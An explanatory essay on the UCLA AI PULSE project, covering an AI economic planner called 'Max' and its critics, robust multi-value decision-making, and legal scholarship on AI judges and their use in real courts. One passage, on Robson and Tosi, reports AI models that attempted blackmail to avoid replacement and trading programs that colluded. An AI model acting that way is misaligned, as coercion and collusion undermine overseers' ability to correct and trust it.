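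Parson began and ended the project undecided about whether Max would be good for people. He suggested studying smaller versions, such as a "Capital Max" that would adjust only the price of capital and compete with Wall Street. He most firmly recommended large, early public investment in AI designed for public benefit, because systems built for private profit may not adapt to other purposes. He reissued the paper through the Cascade Institute in October 2020 with almost the same abstract.

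### The free-market reply

Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* reproduces the most direct reply to "Max", published in *The Wall Street Journal* in July 2025. Marian Tupy, the founder of Human Progress, wrote the reply with Boettke, whom Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2025) also places at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre.

Their central claim is that prices emerge from people trading, so a computer cannot collect them as ready-made facts. When lithium becomes scarce, its price rises because buyers bid against each other with their own money. The higher price then leads people to save lithium or look for substitutes, which produces knowledge that nobody had before. Property gives people something to trade, profits reward those who guess right, and losses stop those who guess wrong. An AI trained on past data has no data on a product that an entrepreneur has not yet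 imagined. The AI company Thinking Machines has used a similar argument from Hayek, in a passage that DBx (2026) quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek.

This is a strong case against Price Max and an even stronger one against Quantity Max, but it is much weaker against Pigovian Max, the design Parson recommended. Tupy and Boettke correctly describe that design as price adjustments added to markets, but they mostly argue against replacing prices. Under Pigovian Max, people still own things, bid for them and discover prices.

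Their argument does apply to the size of the adjustments. Most clean air has no market price, so Max must estimate one from surveys and behaviour. Governments already use such rough estimates when they weigh up regulations. An unregulated market, in effect, charges polluters nothing. A rough estimate of a large harm will often be closer to the truth than zero, though for small or disputed harms it may not be.

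The critics' strongest argument concerns profits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten firms each spend $10 million on a new product and only one succeeds. The successful firm must earn $100 million for the ten attempts to break even. If Max looks only at that firm's accounts, $90 million will look like rent, and if it takes the money, fewer people will try next time. Parson noted that the line between rent and a normal return depends on risk, but thought that removing rents approximately would be good enough. That seems too optimistic for industries where most attempts fail. Gmeiner and Harper's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* puts the failure rate for new consumer products at about 40 percent.

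Robert Gmeiner of Kennesaw State University and Mario Harper of Utah State University also conclude that AI planning would fall short of a free market, but some of their evidence supports Parson. They distinguish planning by command from "indicative" planning, in which the state steers with taxes and subsidies but does not compel. Pigovian Max would be indicative planning. They argue that China retained a good deal of enterprise even though the state manipulated prices and property rights remained weak, which is evidence against the view that state steering must destroy discovery. They expect politics to be the harder problem, because once an AI can reach its goals, success depends on who chooses those goals.

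In *AI and Political Economy*, Gregory Robson of the University of Notre Dame and Justin Tosi of Georgetown University doubt that a planning AI would be neutral. They cite trading programs that colluded in simulated stock markets and AI models that attempted blackmail to avoid replacement. Parson worried about people capturing Max, but largely took for granted that Max would faithfully pursue its assigned goal. If it didn't, it would hardly matter how well the public chose the four settings.

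### AI that serves many values

Max pursues one definition of welfare, even if the public can adjust it. Robert Lempert, who wrote for the project's 2018 workshop, looked for something less centralised. In *Bezos World Or Levelers* (2019), he criticised policy debate for mostly extending current trends and trying to reduce their harms. He asked how AI could make a fundamentally different society possible if its algorithms had different goals from today's.

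A Summer Institute group developed the idea further in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019). They pointed out that nearly all automated systems maximize a single measure. The group preferred "robust" decision-making, which seeks a choice with acceptable results across many possible futures and many views of what matters. Suppose three groups of citizens score two plans out of ten. The first plan gets 10, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6, 6 and 6. A system that adds up the scores picks the first plan, by 20 to 18, while a robust system that requires at least 5 from every group picks the second.

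In their introduction to the institute's papers, Parson and colleagues gave a practical reason to be cautious about optimising for a single goal. Armed forces exist for defence, but they also train many disadvantaged young people and help them get better careers. An algorithm that optimised only for defence could destroy this benefit without anyone deciding to.

The robust approach also has a weakness, because somebody must decide what counts as acceptable and whose values to include. If enough groups insist on high minimums, no plan will pass. The group called its hopes speculative and acknowledged that nobody had yet used the method in machine learning.

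It also called for AI agents that work faithfully for their users. An agent might, for example, bargain on behalf of a group of drivers over terms that a ride-hailing company's system now sets. Such agents would have to serve their users' long-term interests as well as their passing impulses, leave users in charge, and refuse to help with crimes.

The business side may be harder than the technical side. The group ruled out advertising and suggested subscriptions, disclosed fees on transactions, or cooperatives. Donations and volunteer programmers could support the early work. One of the odder proposals was an AI business that competes ruthlessly for a few years under a binding promise to license its technology for free afterwards.

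All of these must compete with rich companies that can offer a similar service at a loss until the newcomer gives up. They must also raise large amounts of capital without promising investors large returns. The group cited OpenAI as a warning, because it had created a for-profit company after failing to raise enough money as a non-profit.

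## How did the project's lawyers expect AI to change courts and the law?

Richard Re, who led AI PULSE with Parson, and Alicia Solow-Niederman, then one of its fellows, predicted that AI would lead courts to rely more on standard procedures and less on discretion and mercy, partly by changing how much people value each. Their article, *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), appeared in the *Stanford Technology Law Review* and is not among the 18 papers in the AI PULSE series.

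### Two kinds of justice

Equitable justice means deciding cases one by one, with room for discretionary moral judgement. For example, a judge might be lenient with a hungry man who stole bread. Codified justice means applying standard procedures to a set of facts, as when an official looks up a disability claimant's age, education and work history in a table to see whether the claimant qualifies for benefits.

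Codified justice is older than AI. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the article's precedents include tables of this kind and the US federal sentencing guidelines, which set a range of prison terms for each combination of offence and criminal record. Real legal systems mix codified and equitable justice, and Re and Solow-Niederman saw merit in both. Codified justice is cheap and treats like cases alike. Equitable justice can deal with cases that no rule-maker foresaw, but it also leaves room for a judge's prejudices.

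### The feedback loop

Lawyers often assume that a new technology arrives, legislators and judges adjust the rules, and everyone's values stay as they were. Re and Solow-Niederman called this "Rule Updating". They thought AI would also cause "Value Updating", in which the technology changes the standards by which people judge the rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI suits codified justice, because it works from recorded data and can apply one procedure to everybody.
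2. It makes codified justice cheaper and faster, and at least makes it look more impartial. Companies that sell the software also have a reason to dwell on the failings of human judges.
3. As people get used to quick, uniform decisions, they care more about uniformity and less about discretion.
4. Courts with these values buy more AI, and developers build more of the kind that courts are buying.

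Sentencing shows how the steps connect. Suppose two burglars have similar records, but one judge gives two years and another gives four. A program trained on past sentences recommends three years for both, and the court adopts it to save time. Anyone can now see when a judge departs from the recommendation, so a judge who gives four years has to explain the extra year. Voters start to see the old variation as mistakes, and the legislature narrows judges' discretion.

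The program has no good way to record remorse, so lawyers spend less time on it. The court collects more of the data the program uses. The next version will seem more accurate, partly because judges have stopped considering things the program could not measure.

The claim about values is the hardest to prove. The sentencing guidelines show that American law can move a long way towards codified justice without AI, so these values can shift. But the US Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, so the law can also move back. Re and Solow-Niederman expected resistance and did not think the outcome was inevitable. They observed that people who rush to adopt perfect enforcement of the rules often come to appreciate imperfect enforcement.

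### Four concerns

The people affected by an AI's decision may be unable to follow how it was reached. A human judge's thinking is hidden too, but judges have to give reasons, which a higher court can check. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, link the right to an explanation to the ability to contest a decision. People who do not know why they lost can hardly identify the court's mistakes.

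Crime records reflect past policing, including any racial bias in it, and a court will probably keep using them until someone proves they are defective. Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledged that AI could make bias easier to see and correct. They were more skeptical of promises of future improvements, because those promises help sell a tool today and its developer has less reason to keep them once a court depends on it.

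A program may also stay the same while the world changes, whereas human judges age, read the news and retire. Re and Solow-Niederman thought the US Supreme Court had changed its views almost immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. They doubted that an AI could make such a change in a way people would accept.

The law might then change to suit the software. Some definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", a moral judgement that is difficult to measure. If a program handled the measurable parts of criminal cases well, legislators might be tempted to redefine murder without that judgement.

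*Disillusionment.* A convicted person might wonder whether a machine would have avoided the judge's mistake. If enough people thought this way, courts would lose authority and able lawyers might not want to become judges. The article concedes that some disillusionment would be healthy, since robes and grand courtrooms can hide arbitrary decisions. This makes disillusionment the weakest of the four concerns. If human judges are as unreliable as the comparison with machines suggests, the public should probably know, even if the courts lose some prestige.

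*Alienation.* People may take less part in the legal system and lose interest in it. Few people enjoy jury service, but it teaches them about the law and gives them some experience of governing. Voters could instead debate how an AI judge should work, much as the public can comment on US agencies' draft regulations. Re and Solow-Niederman doubted that this would replace what juries do, because agencies' consultations have drawn limited public participation.

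*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Better design might therefore reduce litigants' alienation, though it would not restore the role of jurors.

### Testing the remedies

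Re and Solow-Niederman considered four responses and found problems with all of them.

Courts could experiment, starting with minor cases in which both sides consent. They could also give each new process an expiry date and decide in advance how to measure its success. But trial and error is hard to justify when somebody's liberty is at stake, and minor cases may reveal little about serious ones.

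Developers could try to write equity into the software, so that it makes exceptions where a strict rule would be unjust. People would have to agree on what counts as equitable and find a way to check that the program applied that standard. Courts would also still be under pressure to prefer whatever is cheap and uniform.

Sharing the work between judges and AI looked more promising. They could work on the same decision, as they do when a judge receives a risk score and may ignore it. Or they could take separate tasks, with software finding some of the facts and a judge applying the law to them. Jotwell's reviewer gives the example of football, where video evidence generally settles whether a goal counts but is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off, because the referee's sense of fairness matters more there.

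The boundary would be hard to keep in place. People want humans to conduct criminal trials because they value equitable justice, and the feedback loop would weaken that value. A badly chosen division could also combine a judge's inconsistency with a program's rigidity.

Their preferred remedy was for government to shape the market for judicial AI. It could buy only from non-profit organisations, build its own software, or set conditions for suppliers. Fixed conditions would soon be out of date, while flexible ones would depend on judges who felt the same pressure towards codified justice. They therefore wanted legislators to give a lasting role to independent institutions with the expertise to follow the technology and a commitment to existing legal values.

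One of their examples was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which consulted independent ethicists before adopting a tool to screen child welfare reports. Another was a California law to replace money bail with risk assessment. Local courts would have chosen from tools that a statewide judicial body had validated, but voters rejected the law in November 2020, so it never took effect.

The proposal is sensible, but it relies on governments to resist the appeal of cheap, uniform decisions, which is strong when budgets are tight and case backlogs are long. An independent reviewer would need the power to refuse a tool that both the courts and the treasury wanted. Re and Solow-Niederman had modest hopes even for their preferred remedy, which they thought could make the contest fairer but not guarantee its outcome.

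### Eugene Volokh's robot judges

Eugene Volokh, a UCLA colleague whom the law school lists among PULSE's faculty, was much more welcoming. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produces them. He credited a conversation with Re for helping to prompt the essay.

He proposed a contest named after John Henry, the legendary American railway worker who raced a steam drill. A program and ten average human performers would each do ten tasks, such as writing judicial opinions, and a panel of experts would grade the results without knowing who had written what. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average person. It would not have to beat the best, because it would be replacing ordinary judges. For a seat on the Supreme Court, the program would be compared with experienced appellate judges.

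The experts would mark legal opinions by how persuasive they were. Volokh reasoned that a program able to write winning briefs could write the best argument for each possible result, compare the arguments, and adopt the most persuasive one as its decision. If the experts find the opinion persuasive, they have in effect concluded that the result is right. (He proposed a different test for findings of fact.)

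Courts would adopt AI gradually, first as an interpreter and then to draft opinions. If judges kept adopting the drafts, courts could let the AI decide cases. Volokh suggested testing this in arbitration, and a company now sells an AI arbitrator. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are describing their own product, so these claims need an independent test.

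Paar (2026) argues that AI is structurally unsuited to judging, because establishing facts takes social skills and a judge must be able to justify a decision. Volokh's approach answers much of this objection, because he also required AI judges to explain their decisions. If their explanations were as good as a person's, it would not matter to him that the AI lacked human skills.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whose work Jotwell also reviewed, asked what should happen if AI overcame all its practical shortcomings. They still wanted human judges because of a principle they called "role reversibility," which holds that whoever judges a defendant should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's position.

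Volokh's contest also cannot detect the change that worried Re and Solow-Niederman. It compares individual opinions, but in the feedback loop many thousands of decisions together change what people expect. The experts on the panel belong to the same society, and if they had grown used to uniform sentences, they would probably find an opinion favouring uniformity more persuasive. The program could then pass because its examiners' expectations had changed.

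### Rebecca Crootof on hybrid courts

Rebecca Crootof of the University of Richmond thought that courts would soon combine judges with AI but were unlikely to replace judges altogether. Her paper *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) responded to work by the scholar Tim Wu but drew heavily on Re and Solow-Niederman.

An experiment that Crootof describes shows how difficult it is to turn even a simple law into code. Researchers asked groups of programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. For the same driving, software written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while software written to follow its intent issued 1.5. The programs that followed the letter also differed greatly from one another, with a standard deviation of 453 tickets. Much of the discretion therefore remained, but programmers exercised it while writing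 the software, when drivers could not argue with them.

Judges put in charge of the software may trust it too much, approving its mistakes and losing their own skills, or too little, wasting the money the court spent on it. If they follow it on some days and ignore it on others, their decisions may be less predictable than they were without it, a point for which Crootof thanked Re. People learn how far to trust a system by seeing it fail, but in a court each failure may harm somebody.

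Crootof worried most about "lock-in". In common-law countries, judges adapt the law gradually through many small decisions. A program trained on earlier cases repeats past views, and changing it takes money and political effort. In a hybrid court, a human judge can overrule the program but is expected to do so only in exceptional cases. When social attitudes change, unfair results appear in ordinary cases, so none stands out as an exception that needs a judge's attention.

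This is a convincing account of how an old rule could survive under human supervision. Crootof wanted courts to retrain their systems regularly, plan for their replacement, and set aside money for both. Volokh had suggested replacing AI judges every three years, which would help if the replacements learned from something other than their predecessors' decisions. Crootof also saw that lock-in can be useful, since societies write constitutions to make some rules hard to change.

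Jotwell's reviewer mentioned Crootof among the scholars whose themes Re and Solow-Niederman echoed. The reviewer found little in their article that was fully new but praised it for bringing earlier thinking together with unusual clarity.

### What courts do with AI now

China has gone furthest in using AI in its courts. Chesterman (2022) describes systems that show judges similar cases and issue an "abnormal judgment warning" when a proposed decision departs too far from past ones. A court in Suzhou has tried software that drafts the grounds of a decision, including the sentence, with one click. The Nation (2026) reports that AI-judged cases in Beijing take an average of 40 days from registration to resolution, and that litigants accept 98 percent of the rulings. Those figures are second-hand, and it is unclear how much the software decides. A low rate of appeal may also mean only that the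 cases were simple.

The warning system is very close to what Re and Solow-Niederman predicted, because it makes a departure from the usual result look like a fault. But before they had AI, Chinese officials already wanted consistent judgments and relied on senior judges to review decisions. China's experience is therefore better evidence that AI suits codified justice than that AI changes people's values.

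Brazil's courts also use generative AI, which produces text. Ferrari (2026) describes its use in core judicial work, court management and dealings with the public. The National Council of Justice regulates this use through Resolution 615, which it adopted in 2025. The resolution prohibits systems whose results people cannot review, and systems that estimate someone's likelihood of reoffending from personal traits in order to justify a decision.

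American courts have been more cautious about letting AI decide cases. Many judges see risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and the Social Security Administration uses software to check draft disability decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows judges to use AI but cautions them against delegating decisions in cases to it. That October, two federal judges acknowledged in letters to Congress that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors. Both orders had gone out under the judges' names, which is the kind of failure Crootof expected from too much trust in AI.

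The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) calls for a moratorium on AI in decisions about whether to detain people before trial, but accepts its use for lower-risk work such as speeding up intake.

So far, AI has spread much as Re and Solow-Niederman expected. Courts and agencies use it most for large numbers of similar decisions, and more before and after trials than during them. The rules in Brazil and the United States also resemble the division of labour they described. There is much less evidence that judges or the public have come to value discretion less, but that change could take decades to appear.

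Language models complicate the theory. In 2019 it was reasonable to picture a program that scored a defendant from a table of data. Today's models can read a letter of apology and write a thoughtful paragraph about mercy, so AI no longer suits only codified justice. But if every court used the same model, the same approach to mercy would apply to everybody, which is also a kind of standardisation.

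### The fellows' later work

UCLA advertised two AI fellowships. UCLA School of Law's *PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy* (2017) covered 2017 to 2019, so Solow-Niederman seems to have completed the full two-year term. UCLA School of Law's *UCLA PULSE Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy 2018-2020* (2018) offered about $90,000 a year for a second post, which Elana Zeide probably filled. For that post, UCLA wanted research on large-scale effects of AI instead of "colorful fictional treatments or relatively immediate consequences", a focus similar to the middle range that the project's leaders described a year later. UCLA's pages name no other AI fellow.

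Solow-Niederman later taught at Harvard and Iowa, then became an associate professor at George Washington University. In *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she argued that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the usual methods of government agencies. She thought creating a new agency for algorithms would not be enough, because private companies have most of the expertise and resources and can regulate people's behaviour through technical choices, without any public decision. She proposed that governments pay more attention to the data that goes into AI, not only to its results.

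That argument resembles the remedy for courts in that public institutions would act while companies are still developing the technology.

In her later article *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, she argues that AI is blurring the boundary between privacy law and copyright law, and that companies can exploit the confusion to obtain data. A company may argue that material is public enough to collect from the internet, then treat its own collection as too private to disclose. The article won a 2026 Future of Privacy Forum award for papers useful to policymakers, according to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre where she is a faculty affiliate. She has also worked with a Yale clinic on public-records requests about state governments' use of AI.

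Zeide, now at Nebraska, writes about schools and employers. In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2023), she argued that AI in hiring can create an invisible barrier to opportunity. Applicants may never learn that a program screened them out at the start, while those who lose a job to a rival may at least suspect why.

She began working on student privacy before she came to UCLA. In *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* (2017), she argued that teaching software not only collects information about children but also shifts decisions about teaching and assessment from schools to technology companies, and that what it measures comes to define what counts as learning. Schools often adopt such software with far less public debate than the choice of a textbook attracts.
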